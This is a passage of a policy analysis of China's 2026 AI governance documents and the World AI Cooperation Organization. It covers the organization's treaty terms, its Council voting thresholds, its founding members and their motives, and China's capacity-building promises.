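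In September 2025 China proposed the *AI+ International Cooperation Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), on bringing AI into economic and social development. On 17 July 2026, the day after governments signed WAICO's founding agreement, Chinese authorities released three more documents in Shanghai.

The most substantial is a plan for cooperation and development from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, and other departments. Xinhua's *AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan Released* (2026) lists its eight areas: data, computing power, open source, applications, talent, rules and standards, safety, and AI for the common good. Yicai's *国家发改委发布人工智能合作发展行动计划* (2026) carries the Chinese text. The new plan is somewhat more specific than the 2025 plan about what developing countries would receive. It proposes to provide them with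 affordable computing services, to support countries that adapt open-source models to local needs, and to build and run "trusted data spaces" (controlled arrangements for moving data across borders) in some sectors. It also covers the effect of AI on employment, which the 2025 plan left out.

The 2026 plan covers safety in less detail than the 2025 plan. It repeats the language on misuse, transparency and open platforms but omits risk tiers and testing, and it narrows the information countries would share from AI risks in general to cybersecurity threats. Trivium China's *New Action Plan details China's Global South AI push* (2026) calls the plan "unmistakably the new body's to-do list", although the plan does not name WAICO. If so, the list is much clearer about providing computing services and data than about controlling dangerous models.

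Risk tiers reappear in a separate plan on ethics and governance, which the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology guided. Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026) describes proposals for ethical oversight throughout an AI system's life, tiered risk prevention and rules that regulators can adjust quickly. The ministry is to work with international organizations to carry out the plan. Naming a responsible ministry is an improvement on an unspecified "we", but the official account gives no budget or date.

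The third document concerns AI agents, software that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. CADE's *China proposes global cooperation initiative for AI agents* (2026) identifies the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, as the initiative's main sponsor. For a traveller's agent to book a room through a hotel's agent, each has to establish what the other is, whom it acts for and how to exchange a request. The initiative proposes common work on identity and open, non-discriminatory international standards for such exchanges. The full text, in Beijing News' *智能体互信互联互操作全球合作倡议* (2026), has ten points, nearly all of which call for, support or encourage something. One encourages funding and technical support for developing countries but does not specify who would pay. Another calls for respect for different governance models and warns against the one-way export of one's own.

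Neither the commission's plan nor the agents initiative contains a sum, a deadline or an obligation that another government could hold China to. The best-known figure from that week came from Xi's speech, in which he announced 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, according to *China's WAICO and the Contest to Shape the Global AI Order* (India's World, 2026). That promise has a number and a date, and it can be checked separately from the three documents.

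### A state-centred order or a plan for development?

Basu reads the Action Plan as part of an attempt to make global rules reflect the way the Communist Party governs technology at home. Basu argues that training and cheap infrastructure increase China's power in poorer countries, while diplomacy at the UN makes a state-centred approach look legitimate. The precedent is the internet, where few countries at first copied Beijing's system of censorship, but shutdowns and content blocking have since spread, even to democracies such as India and Indonesia. Basu concedes that domestic politics explains most of that spread, and doubts that developing countries will adopt the Chinese vision in full.

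Parts of the text support this reading. Sovereignty is the second of the six principles and appears again in point 11, which calls for a "multilateral" digital order, normally meaning one run by states. The plan does not mention human rights. Point 13 has "multi-stakeholder" in its title but mainly offers dialogue to companies and think tanks.

Yet the plan contains no provision for other governments to censor a model's output or license its developers. A country with strong protections for free speech could carry out all thirteen points and keep those protections intact. The language of sovereignty also no longer sets China apart, since G20 ministers have endorsed something similar under an American presidency. The text supports a narrower claim than Basu's, that the plan gives governments that already want tight control a respectable document to cite. Basu's example of a Chinese language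 model that censors talk of the right to protest wherever it runs is more serious, but this problem arises from using the model and would exist without the plan.

Liang's defence is that China treats AI as an international public good and that this is "more than rhetoric" because concrete measures back it. The column cites as evidence that the Chinese plan uses "global" 20 times, "international" 16 times, and terms for sharing and joint effort 29 times. It contrasts this with the American plan, in which the White House complained of adversaries "free-riding on our innovation and investment". The two plans do differ in tone, but they were bound to, because the American document is a national strategy and the Chinese one is an appeal to the world. Word counts also cannot show that any sharing has taken place.

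In the column defending the plan, Liang also objects that the existing consensus on AI governance is weakly binding and unevenly implemented, yet the plan itself is non-binding. Liang warns that AI is fast approaching a "technological singularity", a hypothetical point at which technological growth becomes uncontrollable, but the plan includes no measure to address this.

The phrase "international public good" is less settled than Liang implies. In the official English text, AI is one. Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, translates the same sentence to say that AI "can also serve as" one. Sinocism's version is easier to defend, because AI becomes available to everyone only if somebody pays to make it so. In *《国际人工智能伦理治理行动计划》发布* (Zhou and Yang, 2026), the state news agency applies the term to the ethics plan itself, calling it an important public good that China provides. A published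 plan meets the economist's definition, but it costs very little to supply.

Liu makes the more convincing case for the plan, arguing that it shifts the focus of governance from technology to development. The overall balance of the thirteen points supports this reading, and the shift answers a demand that Guey and colleagues found Western instruments largely neglect. Liu goes too far only in finding "a commitment to assisting the Global South", because the drafters wrote that such help is needed but did not promise to provide it.

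A third reading fits the documents better than either Basu's or Liang's. Basu Chandola of the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, calls the strategy "selective shaping" in comments quoted by India's World. Chandola argues that China is concentrating on areas where it has an advantage, mainly technical standards, capacity building and coalitions of developing countries, rather than trying to redesign all of AI governance. Chandola adds that China's openness covers the spread of its capabilities but not unrestricted markets or information at home. Selective shaping would explain why the 2026 texts are most definite about computing services, open-source models and standards for agents, all of which Chinese companies can supply or help to write. It may also explain why the texts offer so little on testing frontier models, where the United States has the advantage.

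## The World AI Cooperation Organization

WAICO is the part of China's AI programme that is based on a treaty. China could rewrite the 2025 Action Plan without breaking a promise to anyone, but a treaty gives other governments a text they can hold China to and a council in which they vote. The treaty's importance depends on its terms and on how many governments ratify it.

### From a proposal to a treaty

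The annual Shanghai conference used to issue statements, such as the Shanghai Declaration of 2024. The declaration's signatories agreed on broad aims, including promoting AI development, maintaining safety and improving the quality of life, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (2026). On 26 July 2025, Li proposed a permanent organization, which would need a treaty, an office and staff. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) later described the proposal as China's answer to the Global South's call to close the digital and AI divide.

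Xi promoted the idea on 1 November 2025 at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Gyeongju, South Korea. By mid-June 2026 Chinese officials were announcing faster preparations, as Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) records. Foreign Minister Wang Yi and representatives of 28 other countries signed the agreement in Shanghai on 16 July, just under a year after Li's speech. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed at a second ceremony on 31 July. By November China counted 38 founding members.

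The term "founding member" overstates the commitment of governments that have only signed the treaty. A government that signs a treaty of this kind approves the text and signals that it means to join, but the treaty binds it only after it ratifies, usually with its parliament's consent. China's legislature voted to ratify on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). The legislature's decision attached no reservation, so China did not exempt itself from any article at that stage.

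China was the first of the 38 to approve the agreement, as EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported. The agreement enters into force after three ratifications, so it still needed two more. No second ratification drew attention in the following weeks, although a small country's parliament can approve a treaty with little press coverage. On 9 November a foreign ministry spokesman, quoted by Yicai, still described the organization as being in preparation.

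### Aims and organs

The agreement's operative terms are now public, though early press reports said they were unpublished. Digital Watch, a website on digital policy, has a copy of the agreement. SESEC, a European project that follows standardization in China, cites that copy in its summary, *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. By late August, Magliveras (2026), a professor of public international law at the University of the Aegean, was analysing the agreement's individual articles.

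The agreement creates two main organs: a Council of member states, which makes decisions, and a Secretariat in Shanghai, which carries them out. The Council can also set up subsidiary bodies and working groups. Any state may join, and the Council may admit non-member states and intergovernmental organizations as observers. The United States could therefore follow the work without joining, if the Council agreed. SESEC mentions no similar provision for companies, universities or campaign groups. This fits the "multilateral" order that the Action Plan called for, but it could leave the developers of the most capable models without a formal place.

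SESEC lists three priorities for WAICO. The first is to build capacity through training, joint research and policy exchanges. The second is to match supply with demand, for example by helping a port authority find a company that sells cargo-scheduling software. The third is to support the UN's work on AI. The first two, like much of the Action Plan, are about spreading the technology. The second is also ordinary trade promotion, and Chinese companies would be well placed to benefit.

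Rules and standards are a smaller part of WAICO's work. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by the Regional Commonwealth in the field of Communications (RCC), a body of mostly post-Soviet states, lists the harmonization of technical standards among WAICO's main functions. It also lists interoperability (the ability of systems from different suppliers to work together) and support for open source. To harmonize standards, members might agree to adopt those that existing international bodies write, which would be consistent with the Action Plan, or WAICO might draft its own and compete with those bodies. A working group could do either, so the first few groups that the Council creates will reveal a good deal about WAICO's ambitions.

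The organization's aims include safety in general terms. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes the purpose as developing AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", and SESEC adds mitigating risks. Neither account mentions a procedure for testing models or reporting incidents. *WAICO emerges* (2026), by the international lawyer Hárs, observes that the statements about the new body do not mention human rights. SESEC does list respect for national sovereignty and for the diversity of civilizations among the organization's principles.

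### How few votes could decide

The Council can meet when two-thirds of the member states are present, and it tries to decide by consensus. If consensus is impossible "after every effort has been exhausted", a proposal passes if two-thirds of the members present and voting support it. Because only states that have ratified are members, the number of votes required depends on how many have ratified by the time of the vote. The table assumes one vote for each member, as Magliveras does, and no abstentions.

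| States that have ratified | Needed for a meeting | Votes to pass, smallest valid meeting | Votes to pass, all members present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

Magliveras gives slightly lower figures, 13 votes for an organization of 29 and one vote for an organization of three. But 13 votes is just short of two-thirds of 20, and one vote out of two is only half. Magliveras's figures hold if a member abstains and WAICO follows the UN General Assembly's practice of not counting abstainers as voting. If two members were present and one abstained, the other could then decide alone.

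The underlying worry remains after the correction. Magliveras warns that with three members, WAICO would amount to a bilateral arrangement. Such a Council would also be making decisions when the new organization has to choose its leadership, adopt its procedures and approve its first programme of work. SESEC reported that WAICO's leadership and governance were still unsettled. States that ratify in 2028 could find that China and two partners had already settled these matters, and by Keohane's argument, such arrangements would tend to last. China could easily avoid the problem by delaying the important decisions until more governments have ratified.

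The rules would constrain China more in a larger organization. With 38 members, China would have one vote and no veto. If every member attended, 13 votes would block a proposal, so China would need 12 allies to stop one it disliked. This helps China's credibility. But formal votes may be rare because the organization seeks consensus first, and governments that hope for Chinese data centres have reasons to avoid outvoting China.

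### What WAICO could ask of its members

A vote in the Council matters only if members have to act on the result. Suppose Kenya proposed to the Council that WAICO examine whether a widely used Chinese model would help someone build a biological weapon. If China objected, the members would first have to exhaust their efforts to reach consensus, and then 26 votes in a full Council of 38 could approve the study. If the developer had released the model's parameters, the Secretariat could hire specialists to test it without anyone's permission. If the model ran only on the developer's own servers, the specialists would need the developer's cooperation to see how it was trained or to test it without its safeguards. Neither the ministry nor SESEC describes any duty on China to make the developer cooperate.

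Their accounts also include no power to inspect a laboratory, fine a member or delay a model's release. States have accepted much stronger terms in other fields. For example, governments have agreed to let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit nuclear sites to check that material has not been diverted to weapons. A proposal on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, took up China's July 2025 idea and sketched a WAICO with some authority of this kind, including the power to harmonize safety standards and a role in monitoring. The organization that governments signed up to in Shanghai has a mandate to promote, match and support. It may be able to ask China for a lot, but it has no evident way to compel China to limit its own laboratories.

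The weaker design has advantages. Far fewer governments would have signed within a year if members had to open their laboratories to inspectors, and most signatories have no frontier laboratory to inspect. A mild treaty can also be a first step, since the Council can add working groups later. But China has so far accepted no restraint on its own laboratories through WAICO.

The organization's funding is also uncertain. The summaries by SESEC and the ministry do not explain whether members pay compulsory dues, how they would divide a budget or how much China will contribute. Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS), writes in *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* that little is known about the body's funding or how it will function. The funding arrangement will affect who controls the organization.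 If each member pays a share, the Secretariat can plan several years ahead and depends on all of them for income. If it relies on voluntary contributions, it will tend to run the programmes that its largest donor likes, whatever the Council's voting rules. China, as founder and host, is the most likely large donor. A published budget with a fixed Chinese contribution would be the clearest evidence yet that China is willing to bear costs.

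The same accounts leave out how a member can withdraw. Founding treaties usually let a state leave after a period of notice. Where a treaty has no such clause, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties permits withdrawal only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and the state must give at least twelve months' notice. A dissatisfied government can also stop sending delegates without withdrawing, as members of many international bodies do, and an organization with no power to punish absence cannot force it to return.

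### Beside the UN

The ministry describes WAICO as an "independent intergovernmental international organization" that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. WAICO is meant to help carry out the Global Digital Compact and the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing, but neither his attendance nor these aims make WAICO a UN body. A specialized agency such as the International Telecommunication Union has a formal agreement with the UN on how the two work together. WAICO can support the UN's goals while answering only to its own Council.

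WAICO is in tension with the Action Plan, which made the UN the main channel for AI governance. A finance ministry with only two officials who understand AI cannot send both to the UN dialogue one month and to a Council meeting in Shanghai the next. But neither the UN's scientific panel nor its dialogue runs training courses or finds suppliers for a hospital. If WAICO keeps to practical projects, it will fill a gap left by the UN's new bodies. If it starts writing its own principles and standards, its members will have two places to negotiate the same questions, and China has more influence in WAICO, which it founded, than in the UN.

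### The mediation precedent

China had set up another treaty organization shortly before. The International Organization for Mediation, based in Hong Kong, helps parties settle disputes through a neutral mediator, who can suggest a solution but not impose one. It is open to disputes between states, between a state and a foreign investor, and between companies from different countries. Governments signed its founding convention on 30 May 2025. The convention entered into force in August, and by October it had 37 signatories and eight ratifications.

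WAICO started with almost the same number of signatories as the mediation body, but it was signed sooner and has been slower to win ratifications. The mediation body opened a preparatory office in Hong Kong in early 2023, held its signing ceremony more than two years later, and legally existed only three months after that. WAICO reached signature in under a year, but nearly four months later only China had ratified it. China may have gathered signatures before the other signatories' ministries and parliaments were ready to ratify. Or those governments may have been waiting for China to go first, in which case several ratifications could follow quickly.

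The mediation body's eight ratifications, from 22 per cent of its signatories, are a useful guide to what WAICO might look like in its first year. If the same share of WAICO's 38 signatories ratified, only about eight states would have the right to vote, and as few as four votes could pass a decision in its Council.

After the convention took effect, the mediation organization opened its headquarters in October 2025, with Teresa Cheng, a former justice secretary of Hong Kong, as secretary-general. This was quick and solid institution building. But a mediation service matters only when parties bring it disputes they would otherwise have fought out, dropped or taken to an established court, and the number of ratifications doesn't measure this. Success is also hard to observe from outside, because mediation is often confidential and a settled dispute may never become public.

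The precedent is therefore good evidence that China can start an institution, but much weaker evidence that it can make one influential. WAICO should have results to report sooner than a mediation body, because a mediator has to wait for both sides of a dispute to agree to mediation, while a funded training body can fill a classroom within months. Influencing governance would be harder, because governments would have to change their laws or standards as a result of WAICO's work.

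### A container or a school

Observers disagree about what kind of organization WAICO is. Blablová argues that treating it mainly as a norm-setting body may be the wrong starting point, because governance and standards are only one of its pillars. On present evidence, Blablová thinks it mostly looks like an "institutionalized container" for AI-related activities. China would group projects that it runs with individual countries, or would have run anyway, under one name.

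The announcements made at the launch support this view. Xi offered training places for developing countries, cooperation centres with other regions and an AI weather-warning system. China could deliver all of these through its embassies and ministries, without a treaty or Council, so the projects would presumably continue if WAICO closed. The organization's name would still have some value, because a small country might find it easier to accept help from an organization it belongs to than directly from a great power.

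Michael Caster, who works on China at the free-speech organization ARTICLE 19, puts more weight on how institutions slowly shape practice by convening and training people. For example, an official might take a three-week course in Shanghai and go home with a model procurement contract, a checklist for approving AI systems and contact details for the people who wrote them. If a minister later needed a draft regulation in a hurry, the official would probably start from the checklist. The country's law would then resemble China's, even though nobody had imposed a rule and the Council had not voted on one. Keohane's account of the post-war economic institutions supports this view.

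These two views are compatible, because bilateral courses could shape how officials work even if WAICO is only a container for them. Blablová's view implies that the influence comes from China's own programmes and that WAICO adds little beyond a label, whereas Caster's implies that regular meetings among the same officials would in time have an effect of their own, including between members other than China. SESEC does not settle whether WAICO's open structure will produce real pluralism or the adoption of Chinese-led standards by default.

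Blablová's argument is stronger for 2026 because WAICO has no working secretariat and so has not yet convened or trained anyone. Caster's account is a plausible prediction, but it depends on WAICO having a regular budget and officials who participate repeatedly. It would gain support if, say, Kenya and Indonesia began a project through WAICO without China, or if a regulator named a WAICO course or working group as the source of a new rule. China could also settle part of the dispute by handing one of its existing programmes and its funding to the Council and letting the other members decide how to run it.

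## Which states joined China's organization and which stayed out

By November 2026, 37 governments besides China had signed the WAICO agreement. Their reasons for signing and their membership in other groups are a better guide than the number of signatures to how many are likely to follow China's lead.

### The founding members

SESEC names the first 37 members. It counts Russia as part of Asia.

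| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam | 16 |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Republic of the Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo | 13 |
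| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica | 5 |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia | 3 |

On 9 November a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman put the total at 38, which means one government has joined since early August. The spokesman did not name it, but it is probably not a country as large as India, because China would probably have publicized that signature.

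The late signatures look hurried. An Indonesian minister had said governments could register as founding members until 30 July, and seven of the eight latecomers signed the next day. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026) shows that only Brunei and Togo sent ministers. Diplomats already posted in Beijing signed for the other six. An ambassador's signature has the same legal force as a minister's, but it suggests that the government at home gave the decision less attention.

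*China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026), from the British think tank Chatham House, describes all 29 original signatories as countries of the Global South, which stretches the term to include Russia, Belarus and Serbia. It also reports that a Chinese official privately described plans to expand the membership greatly, mostly within the Global South. Only one more government joined between early August and early November.

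### The absentees

No member of the G7 or the European Union is among the 37 states that joined. India, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Singapore, Egypt, Nigeria and Mexico also did not join, though China might have hoped to attract all of them.

India sent a delegation led by a joint secretary to the Shanghai conference but did not sign. India's World attributes this to concern about Chinese influence in critical technologies and to poor relations between the two countries. India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates have all signed the founding text of Pax Silica and the stricter San Francisco Declaration, so they had a place in an American arrangement to protect.

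Mexico's absence is harder to explain this way, because Bean criticized Pax Silica partly for leaving Mexico out. Mexico still sells most of its exports to the United States, and may have seen little to gain from annoying Washington. Oman was the only Gulf Arab state to sign. Ameerudheen (2026), in *Oman signs agreement establishing global AI cooperation body*, reports that Oman sent an under-secretary from its communications ministry.

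Staying out in 2026 is weak evidence that a government opposes the organization, because a cautious government loses little by waiting to see a budget and a work programme before joining. But the states that stayed out include several of the wealthiest and most populous in the developing world, and China can't claim to speak for the Global South without them.

### What the members bring

According to SESEC, the China Centre for International Science and Technology Exchange estimated that the 37 members cover nearly half of the world's territory and population. Rounded national figures put the population share lower, at about 40 per cent, or 3.3 billion of the world's 8.2 billion people. China accounts for 1.4 billion of them. The other 36 members have about 1.9 billion people, or 23 per cent of the world's population, slightly fewer than the 2 billion who live in the seven absent countries.

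The imbalance is much greater among AI developers. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, writes in CEIAS that the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai have increasingly capable open-weight models. Chatham House compares Moonshot's newest model with those of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. All of these companies are Chinese or American, so of the two countries that build the strongest models, only China belongs to WAICO.

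Computing power is probably almost as concentrated. Brazil has one of the largest economies in WAICO after China's, yet the sociologist Sérgio Amadeu da Silveira told Xinhua in *Adhesión de Brasil a entidad sobre IA impulsada por China* (2026) that Brazil lacks the infrastructure its researchers, universities and government need. They pay large foreign technology companies instead.

China's partners can therefore add little to the organization's capacity to build or test frontier models. They matter more as customers, as regulators of AI within their own borders, and as voters at the UN, where the 37 members hold just under a fifth of General Assembly seats. They joined mainly to get things they lack, which explains much of WAICO's appeal.

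### Why five governments joined

#### Indonesia

Indonesia joined mainly for economic reasons. Airlangga Hartarto, the coordinating minister for economic affairs, signed the agreement and said membership would ensure Indonesia "does not fall behind in AI development", the national news agency Antara (2026) reported. He added that AI should not be "monopolized by any single power". According to Antara, President Prabowo Subianto gave the order to join at a cabinet meeting on 13 July, only three days before the ceremony.

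Hartarto also said that WAICO was established within the framework of the United Nations, which overstates the connection but evidently helped to present the decision at home. Indonesia joined BRICS, a group of emerging economies named after its first five members, in 2025. It is also a candidate to join the OECD, which reviews candidates' laws and policies before admitting them. Indonesia could therefore face pressure over its AI rules from both the OECD and WAICO.

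#### Brazil

Brazil is more open about avoiding a choice. Its government has argued that the country should not depend on a single technological model, Chinese or Western, and says it will talk to every initiative that helps build its digital sovereignty. Xinhua's report of this position is more believable because the position shows some reserve about China. Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) identifies Esther Dweck, the minister for public management and innovation, as Brazil's representative at the signing.

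The magazine ISTOÉ's *Governança IA Brasil* (2026) presents WAICO as a counterweight to Pax Silica. Silva's *Brazil Joins China-Led AI Body WAICO as US Stays Out* (2026) calls Brazil's membership a hedge, a way to keep ties with both powers in case one lets it down. Silva's reading fits better, since Brazil, like Senegal and Serbia, also belongs to the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, which is linked to the OECD. SESEC describes WAICO as that body's counterpart for developing countries.

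#### Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, praised China's leadership and said WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping the future of AI, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Kazakhstan sent a deputy prime minister who is also its minister for AI. It probably hopes to attract partners to Alem.AI, its new international AI centre.

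Even so, Kazakhstan has not tied itself to China alone. It meets regularly with the United States and the other four Central Asian states in the C5+1 forum, and it has a partnership agreement with the European Union. Praise for the host at a conference also does not reliably predict a country's later policy.

#### Kenya

Kenya has taken part in both Western and Chinese work on AI. It signed the Bletchley Declaration at Britain's AI safety summit in 2023, as did Brazil and China. CLBrief's *China, Brazil, India and Other Powers Agree to Cooperate on AI* quotes the declaration's warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most advanced models. A year later Kenya became a founding member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which the United States launched for government bodies that test AI. Of WAICO's 37 members, only Kenya was a founder of that network, so it would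 be well placed to bring testing methods to WAICO if its Council wanted them.

#### Serbia

Serbia has combined more AI governance arrangements than most states. As a candidate for EU membership, it must bring its laws into line with the EU's before it joins, eventually including the AI Act. It signed the WAICO agreement in July. During the autumn session of the UN General Assembly, its foreign minister, Marko Đurić, signed a joint statement on an "AI Opportunity Partnership", which the Serbian government described as a partnership for developing and applying AI. The name closely resembles that of the AI Opportunity Statement, which the United States promoted in June, so the two are probably part of the same campaign.

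Caster, writing for CEIAS, called Serbia's membership of WAICO "a wake-up call" for Europe and urged Europeans to watch which states joined next. Georgia, another EU candidate, signed on 31 July. Caster is right that a European signature makes the organization look less limited to China's usual friends. But Serbia's later signature in New York suggests that its government wanted opportunities from several sides, and the EU still has by far the most influence over Serbia's future AI law.

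### BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organization

Many members already worked with China before WAICO existed, and they may have joined for that reason rather than because China leads on AI. The most important groups are BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organization (SCO), a security and economic group whose largest powers are China, Russia and India. Victor's *Brazilian and Chinese researchers discuss cooperation and ethical boundaries in AI* lists the eleven current members of BRICS.

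The table shows the share of each group's members that joined, excluding China. Russia, Iran and India are counted in both of the first two rows because they belong to both groups.

| States | Number | Among WAICO's first 37 members | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCO members | 9 | 8 | 89% |
| BRICS members | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| UN members in neither group | 176 | 24 | 14% |

Of the 16 countries in at least one of the two groups, 12 (75 per cent) joined, about five times the rate among countries in neither. Ten months before the Shanghai ceremony, nine SCO governments had issued a declaration on AI that welcomed China's capacity-building proposals and promised closer coordination of governance rules and technical standards, based on respect for national sovereignty (Geopolitechs, *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*). All nine later signed the WAICO agreement.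 India belongs to the SCO but was not among the states named in the declaration, and it did not join WAICO.

Membership of these two groups therefore explains well why Russia, Belarus and the Central Asian states joined. It does little to explain why Kenya, Senegal, Lesotho or Serbia did, and 24 of China's 36 partners belong to neither group. It also fails to explain why four BRICS members stayed out: India, the Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Egypt. For India and the Emirates, an American technology partnership seems to have mattered more than BRICS.

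The two explanations also overlap, because China has spent years building influence in both groups. A government that joined WAICO out of loyalty to the SCO was still responding to Chinese diplomacy. India's World reports that China plans to use both groups to expand WAICO. But if governments joined because of existing ties in trade, energy and security, their membership is much weaker evidence that they want China's ideas about AI.

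### Signs of following in the strict sense

Brazil and Indonesia have come closest to changing a policy in China's favour, and neither case is convincing yet.

In August 2026 President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva announced a partnership with two Chinese companies, Huawei and iFlytek. Forum Macao's *Brazil announces partnership with Chinese companies to develop artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a project to expand Brazil's national supercomputing capacity and develop Portuguese-language models, with the equipment in the state of Rio de Janeiro. The announcement came within weeks of the signing, but timing alone doesn't connect the project to WAICO. According to Basu, Huawei already had a critical position in the AI systems of several Latin American, African and Southeast Asian countries before WAICO was founded. The deal would count as following China's lead if a Brazilian official said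 that membership had led to it, or if Brazil adopted Chinese technical standards along with the machines.

Indonesia could become a clearer case of a country following China's lead because it is still writing its AI rules. Antara's *Indonesia strengthens AI governance through WAICO membership* reports that Angga Raka Prabowo, the deputy minister for communication and digital affairs, described membership as a way to align national governance with "international best practices". That shows at least a willingness to learn from the organization. Entrepreneur's *Indonesia Joins China-Initiated AI Body as Its Own Rulebook Takes Shape* notes that WAICO's launch did not establish how its principles would become standards for members to follow. Indonesia therefore has no WAICO standard to copy yet. If its final rules adopted a Chinese system of risk tiers or accepted Chinese safety certificates,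 China would have gained its first important follower.

On other points, governments held their positions before China offered them an organization. At the Paris summit in February 2025, five months before Li Qiang proposed WAICO, Brazil's foreign minister, Mauro Vieira, called for "adequate representation" of developing countries in AI governance, O Mundo Diplomático reported. China gave Brazil a new place to pursue that existing aim, which Keohane would call harmony.

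UN votes do not yet show which states follow China on AI either, because the General Assembly adopted China's 2024 resolution on AI capacity building by consensus. Blablová expects WAICO to give China "a standing constituency for its UN positions", and Basu expects China to use it to agree on positions before UN meetings. A contested vote would test both predictions, and they would gain particular support if a member such as Kenya or Brazil reversed an earlier position to side with China.

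### Basu's claim, two months later

In July 2026, 28 governments, most of them from developing countries, joined China in signing the WAICO agreement. Basu had written on 21 May that developing countries had not backed the new institutions China proposed, a claim that the signing made out of date. Basu also wrote that these countries had not explicitly endorsed China's AI diplomacy. That was already too strong in May, because the SCO declaration had welcomed parts of China's programme in September 2025.

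Basu argued more broadly that governments in the Global South would keep working with China, the EU and the United States for their own development, and would not adopt China's state-centred vision wholesale. Most of that argument still holds after the signings. Brazil, Kenya, Indonesia and Serbia have all joined the Chinese organization while keeping or adding other ties, and Brazil's government has said this is its policy. Ettore Arpini, who founded the Brazilian organization Plures, told Xinhua that links with both Chinese and Western initiatives could give Brazil a significant role in the geopolitics of AI.

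Basu also expected these governments to see value in liberal norms and human rights safeguards, but there is less evidence for that. Vieira did warn in Paris that uncontrolled AI could harm democratic systems. But Indonesia's ministers mostly promised growth, access and safe, ethical AI, and *Uzbekistan Becomes a Founding Member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization*, from Uzbekistan's Ministry of Justice, emphasizes the exchange of advanced technologies. These governments seem to be hedging between suppliers more than between values. If so, they are more likely to drift towards Chinese practice than Basu suggests, since a government that chooses mainly on price and access may adopt the supplier's standards without much debate.

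The United States has made hedging more attractive. Blablová argues that rapidly changing US policies, including the June restrictions on Anthropic's models, could make China look like the more stable partner. Brazilian and Indonesian officials already wanted a second source of technology, and the restrictions gave them a good example of why they might need one.

Governments find it harder to join both the American and Chinese initiatives as the commitments become more specific. Some belong to both Pax Silica and WAICO, but none of the ten signatories of the San Francisco Declaration is among WAICO's first 37 members. One reason may be that the American meeting was mainly for Pax Silica's founders, who were already close partners of the United States. Another may be that a government can easily sign two statements in favour of AI opportunity, but would struggle to help the United States identify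 and protect sensitive technology while sharing its own research through WAICO in Shanghai.

Not every member can balance WAICO against Western AI arrangements. Russia, Iran and Cuba have spent years under American sanctions and have few such arrangements. Their support is more dependable, but it does little to show that China has won anyone over. Indonesia, Brazil and Kenya can choose between suppliers, so a change in their laws or standards would be much better evidence of Chinese leadership.

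## Capacity building: what China has promised and delivered

Many of the governments that signed the WAICO agreement wanted skills, services and equipment they lacked. China offers these mainly through capacity building, where it has also made its most definite promises. Capacity building is therefore a good test of how much China will spend to lead.

### A resolution that everyone could support

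On 1 July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on AI capacity building without a vote. It had 143 co-sponsors, about three quarters of the UN's members. The United States supported it, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. The Assembly had adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI a little over three months earlier.

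The UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) covers only non-military AI. It encourages developed countries, and developing countries that are able to, to provide more training and technical help, do more joint research, and transfer technology "on mutually agreed terms". It also calls for more financing but sets no target. The Secretary-General was to report on the problems of developing countries "within existing resources", that is, without new money.

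The resolution's repeated calls for respect for human rights, which are absent from the 2025 Action Plan, probably made it easier for Western governments to accept. It also calls for a "non-discriminatory business environment", which suits China, whose companies face American restrictions. The consensus shows that almost every government agrees poorer countries need help with AI, but the resolution did not commit China or anyone else to pay for it.

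China and Zambia launched the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building at the UN in December 2024. The group is informal and holds meetings and seminars. It did not yet exist in July, although Basu credits it with introducing that month's resolution. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs attributes the text to China and a "core group", and says the Group of Friends was formed after the resolution was adopted.

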